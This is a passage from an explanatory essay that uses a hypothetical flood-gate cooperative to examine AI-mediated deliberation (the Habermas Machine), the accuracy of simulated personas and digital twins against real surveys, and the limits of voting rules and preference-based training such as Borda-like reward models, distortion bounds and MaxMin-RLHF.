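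The developers never showed Claude's statements to the residents, so nobody knows whether the residents would have accepted them. Claude was also working from its own summary, which had already dropped the street names and internet companies. A current model given the original comments and told to be specific might do much better. The residents' pointed demands also came out of Polis, which suggests that counting votes on separate comments can find substantive agreement. In this case, the model dropped the substance when it rewrote the comments.

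### Training a model to write statements a group would endorse

Other researchers who hold this view have built tools that propose wording for people to accept or reject. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained one at DeepMind with the help of 3,211 people in the United Kingdom. Participants worked in groups of four or five. Each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits, then rated statements that a model had written for the group.

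The system has three parts. A version of Chinchilla, fine-tuned on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, reads the group's opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A reward model then takes one member's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how strongly that member would agree, so the same statement can score high for a farmer and low for an oyster grower. Finally, a welfare function combines the members' scores into one number for each candidate, and the system shows the group the candidate with the highest number. The function is

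W = [ (1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

where uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i, n is the number of members, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied members get. When α is 0, W is the average score. As α approaches 1, W approaches the geometric mean, which drops sharply if anyone's score is low. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. With three households and two statements, the choice of α can change the winner:

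| Statement | Farm | Town home | Fishing family | α = 0 | α = 1 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate fully in a flood | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Open it halfway and share the costs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

Opening the gate fully scores highest by the average, and opening it halfway scores highest by the other two welfare functions. In the experiment, however, the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to the average agreement or the lowest. Bakker and colleagues point out that choosing by the average had already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. The 16 candidates may also have been too similar to present a trade-off like the one in the table.

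Groups preferred the system's statements to those of a model that had only been prompted more than 70 per cent of the time. When members started out on different sides of a question, the system found a statement they all at least somewhat agreed with in 41 per cent of cases. Participants preferred their favourite system statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65 per cent of the time. This last comparison favours the system, because the members had been giving their own views rather than trying to write something everyone could accept.

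For some statements, the researchers gave the model only three or four of the five members' opinions without telling the group. The members left out agreed with the result less, by an average of 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the model was using the particular opinions it received rather than just writing pleasant statements that would suit anyone. In the cooperative, if the fishing families were at sea when the questionnaire went out, the statement could suit them less even if it seemed to them as well written as ever.

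### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this method into the Habermas Machine, which they described in *Science* in 2024. It drafts statements and predicts each member's agreement in the same way, but then turns the predictions into a ranking for each member. It combines these rankings with the Schulze method, the voting rule that *Habermolt* later used. Using rankings avoids comparing how strongly different people agree.

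The predicted election only decides which drafts the members see. The members then rank those drafts themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements and runs another predicted election. The members rank the new drafts, then choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about fifteen minutes per question.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They included a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the country's population. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were participants picked at random to write for their groups, so the result is a modest advantage over amateurs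 and does not show how the machine would compare with a professional. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, since it wrote in seconds what took a person several minutes.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided after the process than before it. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more than their proportional share. Because the members never spoke to one another, the drop in division counts against Lazar and Manuali's expectation that language models would do little to change people's political views. They would probably reply that the participants were considering questions that mostly didn't affect them directly. A fishing family with its living at stake might be less willing to change its views.

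The machine is named after Habermas, but it may not fit his theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may therefore discourage people from voicing disagreements they ought to discuss. The machine also has some control over the agenda, because members can vote only for the drafts they are shown. People may also be unwilling to use such systems. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, although that study did not show them what the AI could produce.

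Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a tool for people who lose a group decision. An AI interviewer talks to participants for 45 minutes about their lives and their experience of issues such as the minimum wage. A model then predicts how far each person would support a proposal and places them on a map of the group, where others can read and hear excerpts from the interviews. People can dispute the model's prediction about them. The researchers tested the tool on 181 paid online participants, all of whom saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the map considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more than those who had not. However, they were not consistently more willing to engage with the others, and the vote was hypothetical, so losing it had no real consequences. The result suggests that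 people who lose a vote care about hearing from the other side, which a predicted vote alone does not let them do.

### Deciding for people who are not there

One reply to the fourth view is that elected representatives also decide for people who are absent, as the cooperative's board does all year. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent people poorly, and that AI agents might one day follow a person's preferences more faithfully. They think this is worth trying, although they expect it to fail for other reasons. Some of those reasons apply to the board too, since members don't take part in its meetings or change their minds there. Cosmos Institute accepts this consequence, and criticises modern representative government for producing decisions without forming citizens. The board still differs from a model because members chose the people on it, can question them and can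 vote them out. To give members similar control over a model, the cooperative would have to make particular people answerable for what the model does.

The other reply is that somebody must decide when the members cannot be gathered. The Habermas Machine needs fifteen minutes with every member at a keyboard, but the cooperative has only twenty minutes and its hundred households are asleep. Cosmos Institute concedes that political decisions "must be made somehow", and that it is better to use a procedure that draws on the citizens as fully as possible. Lazar and Manuali, who recommend keeping models out of the formal decision, do not discuss emergencies. If the model stays out in this case, the engineer has to decide alone for a hundred households, which does little for equality or participation either.

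At 3 a.m., the choice is whether the engineer decides with or without knowing what the members said. Under Revel and Pénigaud's compass, she could look at the prediction as long as it did not bind her. This is a real concession to the first view, because advice can be nearly binding in an emergency. The fourth view has more to offer in the months before the flood, when the farms and the fishing families could draft a flood plan with a tool like the Habermas Machine, argue about it in person and vote on it. The engineer would then carry out the members' own decision, at least in the kinds of flood they had thought of.

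## Do model predictions match what members would say?

On a night that no flood plan covers, the engineer has only the model's prediction of 58 votes for opening halfway and 42 for opening fully. How much she should rely on it depends on how often such predictions are correct. Most researchers test them against opinion surveys, which record what people think now. One Korean study also compares a simulated discussion with a real one, which comes closer to testing considered judgement.

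### Measuring the match

The simplest measure is the gap, in percentage points, between the share of people who choose an option and the share the model predicts. A small gap for the whole group can hide large errors inside it, as in this invented case:

| Households | Want the gate fully open | Model's prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 farms | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| 30 town homes | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
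| 10 fishing families | 0% | 60% | 60 points |
| All 100 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The model predicts the total exactly, but only because it wrongly counts six fishing families as wanting silt on their own oyster beds. It also ranks the farms as the least keen group, when they are the keenest. Of the three comparisons between groups, it gets only the one between town homes and fishing families right. Random guessing would get half right on average.

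The model's answers may also vary too little. If most farmers want the gate fully open, a model may give that answer for all sixty, including those who disagree. To detect this, researchers compare the spread of the model's answers with that of people's answers, or count how often two members of the same group give the same answer.

For a single member, the natural measure is the share of their answers that the model predicts correctly. People don't always give the same answer twice, so careful researchers ask everyone the same questions again after a couple of weeks. If a member repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the model matches 72 per cent, the model's relative accuracy is 72 divided by 80, or 90 per cent. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because predicting the most popular answer for everyone might match 60 per cent, which is a relative accuracy of 75 per cent.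 It is more informative to report that the model covered 12 of the 20 percentage points between that baseline and the member's own consistency.

### 640 Korean personas

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had language models answer as personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people. The 640 Korean personas included four for every combination of sex, age band, education and region, and each had a written life story. The models answered eight questions from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. Each question offered two positions, such as promoting flexible work for parents or raising the cap on parental-leave benefit.

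Predictions from the main model, GPT-6 Sol, differed from the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points per question, or 29 points when the researchers compared them group by group. All of the model's personas preferred flexible work, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents. Looser income limits on housing loans were the choice of 98 per cent of personas and 53 per cent of real respondents. The Korean public was fairly evenly divided on most of these questions, so guessing an even split every time would have produced an average error of only about 9 points.

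The personas were no better at showing which groups favoured a position more. They got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. When Jang and colleagues looked only at the 39 comparisons where real groups differed by more than 5 points, the personas got 14 right and 19 wrong. For example, personas over 60 were the age group least likely to choose tougher penalties over voluntary efforts to protect the environment. Real people over 60 chose penalties slightly more often than people in their twenties.

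The personas also agreed with one another far more often than real people did. On three questions, the researchers used the original survey format, in which people pick first and second choices from eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people matched in the same way.

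Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned in a 2025 paper, which Jang and colleagues cite, that language models standing in for people can misportray identity groups and flatten them, treating their members as interchangeable. Such a model would cast a typical farmer's vote for a farmer whose daughter grows oysters. Flattening may also explain why the agents on *Habermolt* wrote such similar opinions for different users.

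American pollsters have found much the same. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents also estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A model that gives every farmer the typical farmer's answer hides the differences among farmers, and this also makes farmers and fishing families look more different than they are.

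Jang and colleagues then varied how much they told the model about each persona. It missed by 41 points with no description, by 39 when told only that it was a Korean citizen, and by 30 when also given sex, age, education and region. Adding the life stories did not reduce the gap further, perhaps because the stories were invented.

The other five models' predictions were off by 23 to 31 points, and none of the five predicted the right direction in most of the comparisons. Several were small, cheap models, and the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in all of them, so a stronger model with reasoning switched on might do better. However, GPT-6 Sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1 mini, so newer models are not necessarily more accurate.

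### Agents in discussion and agents alone

On the second view, discussion should correct some of these errors. Jang and colleagues put the personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the discussion so far and spoke once. Each agent also gave its position in a private survey before the discussion and after each round.

The transcripts looked like good deliberation. Two other language models rated the agents as giving reasons, staying respectful and replying to each other more as the rounds went on. Between 41 and 50 per cent of the agents, depending on the model, had changed sides by the end.

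The researchers then ran the same agents in isolation, so that each saw only its own earlier remarks. Between 39 and 44 per cent still changed sides. For five of the six models, the average final count in a group of six differed by less than half an agent from the count after discussion. For example, when GPT-6 Sol's agents considered whether to put the environment ahead of economic growth, an average of 5.7 out of six chose the environment, with or without discussion. Discussion had some effect on individual groups, mostly on the one question that had initially divided the personas.

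Whether the instructions restated each agent's starting position mattered far more. When the researchers did not mention it, about half of the agents changed sides. When one line at the start restated it, almost none of GPT-6 Sol's agents changed sides, and no more than 27 per cent did so in any model. With the same hundred households, the cooperative could therefore get a meeting where many agents change sides or one where few do, depending on whether its contractor includes that line.

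Readers can't tell from the transcript whether the arguments changed the result. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on justification, respect and responsiveness as groups in which many did. Leike counted a readable transcript among the advantages of simulated deliberation, and it does let people check the arguments.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered a survey before receiving any information, another after presentations and study materials, and a last one after a three-day deliberative session. The organisers later released individual records from the first survey without names, so Jang and colleagues could base their agents on real people.

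They used 498 records, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinions, sexes and ages. Each agent received its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then held discussions in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

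| | At the start | After the information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43% | 39% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89% | 61% | 43% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six models ended with a majority for halting it. At the start, only Claude Haiku 5.5 was close enough to the panel for chance to explain the difference. The information slightly raised the panel's support for resuming but lowered support in five of the six models. Discussion then shifted the agents' support by up to 18 points, while the panel's barely changed. Agents working alone ended within 9 points of those in discussion. Jarrett and colleagues would judge AI representatives by whether the outcomes are as good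 for members as if they had taken part themselves, and these agents reached the opposite decision from the panel's.

The panel's figures leave out undecided members, so they changed less than members' opinions did. More than a third of the panel had no firm position at the start, compared with 3 per cent at the end. Those who made up their minds evidently left the balance of opinion about the same. The models also produced different estimates of how many people were undecided at the start. When the researchers offered the agents an undecided option, between 11 and 67 per cent chose it, depending on the model.

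The agents were also strangely sensitive to the source of an argument. Jang and colleagues gave each one a short statement against its current position and varied only the stated source. When the statement was labelled as the agent's own previous remark, 93 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's agents switched sides. With no source, 75 per cent did, and when it was attributed to another participant, only 18 per cent did. The other models' agents also switched less often for a fellow participant's statement than for an anonymous one.

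The models had probably read about the case in training, since all six could name the panel's real recommendation when asked directly. This knowledge did not explain the errors, because no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel when the researchers replaced the plant's name with a fictional one.

For the 21 pairs of groups that differed by more than 5 points in the first survey, the agents correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 cases, depending on the model. This is far better than the 49 out of 110 in the other test, possibly because these agents had a party affiliation and the reactors were a well-known political issue. But the models' estimates of each group's support were still off by an average of 10 to 32 points. The engineer needs an accurate level of support, because an error of 9 points is enough to turn a majority of 58 households for halfway into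 a minority.

The simulated agents also had much less information and discussion than the real panel. The panel had three days with experts, question sessions and moderators, while each agent had five facts about its person, two short summaries and three turns to speak. Better-informed agents might have matched the panel more closely.

### Two hours of interview

The best evidence that model predictions match what people would say comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played games for real money and took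 part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The often-quoted relative accuracy of 85 per cent comes from an early version of this study. A revision from late 2026 uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives fuller comparisons. The researchers had the model predict a person's answers to 150 survey questions from different kinds of information about that person, after removing those answers from the information.

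| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics alone, the model did little better than giving everyone the most common answer. It did no better with a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, at 59.7 per cent. With both the interview and the survey answers, it closed about two thirds of the gap between giving the most common answer and people's own consistency. Its answers also varied more, from 70 per cent as much as people's with demographics alone to 87 per cent as much with the fuller information.

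When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 per cent of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The equivalent of twenty-four minutes with each household might therefore be enough, and the cooperative could realistically ask for that.

In the games, participants had to decide how much money to keep, share or risk for a common benefit. However, no amount of information made the model's predictions better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Its choices were also closer to those of a person who only wants to earn as much as possible. The flood gate decision also involves what one household will give up for another, so a model with this bias could underestimate how many farmers would accept a wet field to save the oyster beds.

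Three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, a fourth holds shares in it, and a fifth founded another company in the same business. They collected the data before founding either company. The design is also strong, because the comparison with people's own second answers makes the results hard to exaggerate.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar subjects

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, although the people they modelled had also supplied a great deal of information. A digital twin, in their sense, is a language model given enough information about a real person to answer as that person. They built theirs from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In an earlier test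 on the same dataset, twins reached a relative accuracy of 88 per cent.

The researchers invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They registered the studies and outcomes in advance. The closer a twin's answer came to the person's own, the higher its accuracy score. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one step out of six and scored 0.833.

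On this scale, the twins averaged 0.748, models with only demographic information 0.746, models with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. So the hundreds of extra answers made almost no difference to accuracy, though they helped somewhat in distinguishing people from one another. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match, against 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues compare the 0.20 correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

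The twins' group averages were typically off by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers calculated that asking about ten people would estimate an average equally well. If the engineer could reach ten randomly chosen households by phone, she might learn as much as she would from a hundred twins of this quality.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the pollsters Morris, Leff and Enns tried to reproduce popular commercial methods and found a similar pattern. One system came within about 2 points of real polls on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people would support for Congress, but it missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Neither bigger models nor more data helped. Their publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in this result, as some of Park's colleagues do in theirs.

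### Models trained on survey answers

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on people's earlier answers, as the Brazilian study did with choices between policies. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries. Each result shows how one group in one country answered one question, and the model did not train on any individual's answers.

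The model starts from the national result for a question and predicts how a particular group differs from it. On recent surveys of the kinds it had trained on, it correctly predicted the direction of 84.3 per cent of clear group differences. A simple statistical model, which adds the group's usual difference to the national figure, got 76.8 per cent right. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, without this training, scored between 79 and 83 per cent when given the same national results.

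These figures look far better than Jang's 49 out of 110, but the task was much easier because every prediction started from the correct national result. Imam measured error as the share of a group's predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real ones. On new questions from familiar surveys, the trained model's error was 4.5 per cent. Assuming that every group answered like the nation gave 5.6 per cent, so most of the accuracy came from the national result.

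In another of Imam's experiments, the model predicted what share of passengers would change their travel habits because of a planned metro closure. Starting from a conventional estimate of 9.3 per cent, it predicted 11.8 per cent. Without the estimate, it predicted 45 per cent, and its answer hardly changed with the length of the delays. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows which figure is closest, but two predictions from one model should not be that far apart.

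Training also helps less as questions become less familiar. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more accurate than Imam's model. On a transport operator's survey, an earlier version of his model made the predictions worse than the starting figures. Imam sells a product based on the model. He has not disclosed its training sources, so other researchers can't reproduce his results exactly. He also describes a more encouraging case, in which Kolluri and colleagues trained a model called SOCRATES on 2.9 million individual answers from social-science experiments. SOCRATES matched the range of answers in new studies 26 per cent better than the same model did before training.

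### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that models predict people less accurately from demographic labels than from what those people say themselves. To isolate this effect, Park and colleagues kept the model and questions the same, and accuracy rose by 12 points when they replaced the labels with real interviews and survey answers. Jang's personas had only labels and fictional biographies, and even the Shin-Kori agents had only five facts each. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do after a long conversation with each member.

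But Peng's twins had people's own answers and still failed, so the subject of those answers must matter as well. Someone's views on religion and the family are a good guide to their views on abortion, but personality tests and reasoning puzzles are a poor guide to whether they will share a news article. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting to predict views on exercise. Differences in the models and in how each team scored answers may also explain some of the contrast. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests with the newer model, the simulations with interviews and survey answers were closer to the actual person than to a demographic stereotype, reversing the earlier finding.

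Fine-tuning adds a smaller improvement, which depends on the right data. In Park's study, an open model called Qwen3.5-27B matched 69.0 per cent of answers with the interviews and surveys as input but no fine-tuning, and 75.2 per cent after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on demographics alone gave 62.2 per cent, so fine-tuning did not make up for having little information about the person. The fine-tuned model was also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting, which a group facing a new emergency would not have.

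The cooperative is therefore badly placed on almost every count. Its questionnaire mentioned floods once, the model has no comparable vote to start from, and the question involves real sacrifices. Before the next flood, the cooperative could interview every household about floods, oysters and compensation, and ask directly about several gate positions. The model would then have members' answers to some questions that are now unfamiliar, though it is hard to know in advance which questions will come up.

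### Predictions on record before a vote

Nearly all of this research compares models with survey answers, which people lose nothing by giving. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) distinguishes estimating how many people would vote for a candidate today from predicting the count of ballots. Anyone can check the prediction once the ballots are counted.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* checked synthetic survey data in this way in 14 American races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages published on the same day. The synthetic error was still far smaller than Jang's 30 points. But elections between two well-known parties are a very familiar subject, so this result is weak evidence of how well models would predict answers about floods.

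To test a group model, its developers would need to record its predictions before the group votes. Suppose the cooperative will vote next month on whether to pay for dredging. The developers would write down the predicted vote of every household, the predicted totals for farms, town homes and fishing families, and the rule for scoring the predictions. They would then publish a hash of the file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Imam has done this for the metro closure. To test AI representatives as well, the developers could record and hash two more sets of predictions of how members will vote after a meeting, one from agents that had talked to each other and one from agents working alone.

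If the ballot is secret, the developers can check individual predictions only for members who volunteer to reveal their votes. Separate ballot boxes for the three groups would give each group's totals. Asking the volunteers the same question again two weeks later would show how consistent they are, though some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

The model should also have to beat simpler alternatives: an even split, the result of the last similar vote, telephone calls to ten random households, and the engineer's own guess. None of these studies made the last comparison, but it is the most important one at 3 a.m., because the cooperative would otherwise rely on her guess.

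One vote would show very little, since a coin toss would predict the winner of a two-way vote correctly half the time. Over ten such votes, coin tosses would get nine or more right only about 1 per cent of the time. Some of the votes should be on subjects the questionnaire did not cover. If the model also beat the engineer's guess on those subjects, both for the fishing families and for the total, supporters of virtual democracy would have the evidence they now lack.

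## Whose view prevails when members disagree?

Suppose the cooperative's model passes all these tests and, on the night of another flood, predicts exactly how every household would rate each gate position. The households disagree, so the engineer still needs a rule for turning a hundred sets of ratings into one decision before she can set the gate.

This flood differs from the last one. The surge from a fully open gate would wreck the town's quay. A half-open gate is now the worst position for the oyster beds, because the slower current drops all its silt there instead of carrying some out to sea. The households would rate the positions from 0 to 10 as follows:

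| | Open | Half | Shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 farms | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 30 town homes | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 fishing families | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| First choices | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Average rating | 6.7 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Lowest rating from any group | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Borda points | 130 | 120 | 50 |

Sixty households rank Open first, so it wins a majority vote. Half has the highest average rating. Shut is best for whichever group fares worst, since nobody rates it below 5. A Borda count, which here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, puts Open just ahead of Half.

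Majority voting therefore selects the farmers' favourite, the highest average selects the town's, and protecting the worst-off group selects the fishing families'. If members had to choose a rule on the night, each group would have a reason to back the one that suits it, and the farmers would win that vote too. Members are more likely to agree in the spring, when the farmers don't yet know whether the next flood will put them in the majority.

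### What each rule costs

Majority voting needs only each household's first choice, and a household gains nothing by exaggerating how much it cares. But the vote doesn't measure how much the outvoted households lose. The farms would lose only 2 points each if the gate opened halfway instead of fully, while the town homes would gain 7.

The average does count those points, but using it means assuming that an 8 from a farm means as much as an 8 from an oyster grower, which is very hard for the cooperative to check. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the farms claimed to rate Half at 0 instead of 8, Half's average would drop to 2.7 and Open would win.

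Protecting the worst-off group can save people from ruin, but it can also impose large losses on everyone else. If the fishing families rated Half at 4.9 instead of 0, the rule would still select Shut. Ninety households would each lose 3 or 4 points so that ten could gain about 1 point each.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

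- It turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for the group.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how members order those two, and not on where they place a third.
- No single member's ranking always prevails.

With 60 farms, Open beats each of the other gate positions in a pairwise comparison. But suppose the three groups had the same preferences and there were 40 farms, 30 town homes and 30 fishing families. Then 70 households would prefer Open to Half, 70 would prefer Half to Shut, and 60 would prefer Shut to Open. These majorities form a cycle, so they give no consistent ranking.

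A Borda count always produces a ranking, but it breaks the condition about third options. Suppose the original hundred households could also choose a gate that is 45 per cent open, and every household ranks it just below Half. With four options, a first choice earns three points, a second two and a third one. Half now gets 220 points and Open 200, so Half wins, although 70 households still prefer Open to Half.

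The theorem doesn't show that group decisions are arbitrary or that all rules are equally bad. With only two options, majority voting meets every condition. With more options, it still gives a consistent ranking if each household has an ideal gate opening and likes other positions less the further they are from it. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to the average, which uses ratings, provided that different people's ratings are comparable.

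### Why pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues means that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would rank the gate positions by their average share of wins, as a Borda count does. Open would come first, because it wins 70 per cent of comparisons with Half and 60 per cent with Shut, an average of 65 per cent. Half would come second, because it wins 30 per cent against Open and 90 per cent against Shut, an average of 60 per cent. Shut would come last, with an average of 25 per cent.

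If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for Open, 1.03 for Half and 0 for Shut. A model trained to score well would open the gate fully, even though Half has the higher average rating, because each town home's 7-point preference for Half counts as one win, the same as each fishing family's 1-point preference for Open.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no method can always recover the order of the options' average ratings. Pooled training gets the order right if people's ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every option. The cooperative is far from meeting this condition, since its members all rate Shut 5 or 6, while their ratings of Open range from 1 to 10.

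The Borda count in effect replaces each rating with its rank among that person's ratings, which reduces the influence of very strong preferences. This hurt the low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, so the effect is sometimes welcome.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. When the 45 per cent position is available, Half beats Open by 220 points to 200. If 21 of the farms falsely claimed to prefer 45 per cent to Half, Half would fall to 199 points and Open would win. Developers have even more influence, because they usually decide which answers the raters compare. Adding or removing the 45 per cent position changes the winner even if every rater's preferences stay the same.

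### When training reverses a unanimous preference

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) checked preference training against two standard conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality, one of Arrow's conditions, requires the reward model to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, and the reward model can express that ranking, training produces it.

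They studied linear reward models, which weight an answer's features much as the early virtual democracy systems did. They proved that the standard training method and a wide range of similar methods can violate both conditions.

In the proof, a majority and a minority disagree about almost everything, but both prefer one option, c′, to another, c. The majority prefers c′ because it has more of one feature, and the minority prefers it because it has less of another. Training produces weights that reflect neither reason strongly enough, so c gets the higher score. Similarly, every household might want a siren to sound before the gate moves, the farms to save their cattle and the fishing families to save their boats, and the trained model might still not sound it.

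Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. The rule counts how many other options each option beats by a majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option with the most wins among those that some set of weights could put in that place. Only rankings that respect every unanimous preference are allowed. Their results are theoretical, but *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated the conditions less often than standard training did on both synthetic and real preference data.

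These repairs won't help the fishing families. Ge and colleagues' rule always ranks a majority's first choice at the top, so the 60 farms would get a fully open gate in every flood like this one.

### How much average benefit comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far a method that learns from comparisons can fall short of the highest average. Their measure, distortion, is the largest value that this ratio can take:

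best achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the method's choice

For the Borda winner in the cooperative, the ratio is 7.5 ÷ 6.7, or about 1.12. This is a modest loss, but other groups could lose much more.

Gölz and colleagues put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that people choose more consistently when they have more at stake, following the Bradley–Terry formula, and β is a number that sets how consistent they are overall. At β = 5, someone who gets everything from one option and nothing from the other picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

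(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and asking more people doesn't reduce it.

The proof uses a small minority with a great deal at stake. For example, a fifth of the members might get a utility of 1 from a special option and 0 from every other option, while the rest get 0 from the special option and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority picks the special option almost every time, and the majority, with little at stake, leans only slightly the other way. Comparisons between the special option and any other then come out almost exactly even. No method can tell from these results which option is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and the average for every other option is 0.08.

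For standard preference training, Gölz and colleagues could guarantee only that distortion stays below the square of that limit, about 6.4. Developers usually also keep the model close to its starting point, which can make the worst-case distortion grow exponentially with β. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee with or without this constraint. It looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no alternative would beat on average in pairwise comparisons.

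In the cooperative, though, Nash learning would also choose Open, because Open beats both other positions. If the cooperative had 40 farms, 30 town homes and 30 fishing families, Nash learning would choose at random, with a 40 per cent chance of Open, 40 per cent of Shut and 20 per cent of Half. A chatbot can easily vary its answers like this over millions of conversations, but the cooperative would be setting its gate at random.

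Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the best guarantee to every group that developers name in advance. Their method gives different people different answers. If half of the users want one answer and half want another, any single answer disappoints half of them, but a model that knows who is asking can give each user the answer they want. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method can't give households different answers about the gate, because all hundred have to live with the same position.

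### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) do this without knowing who belongs to which group. They start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best fits that person's choices. They then retrain each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. At each step of training the language model, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the model to raise that group's reward.

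They also used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes and measured how pooling the ratings affects a minority. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70 per cent of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

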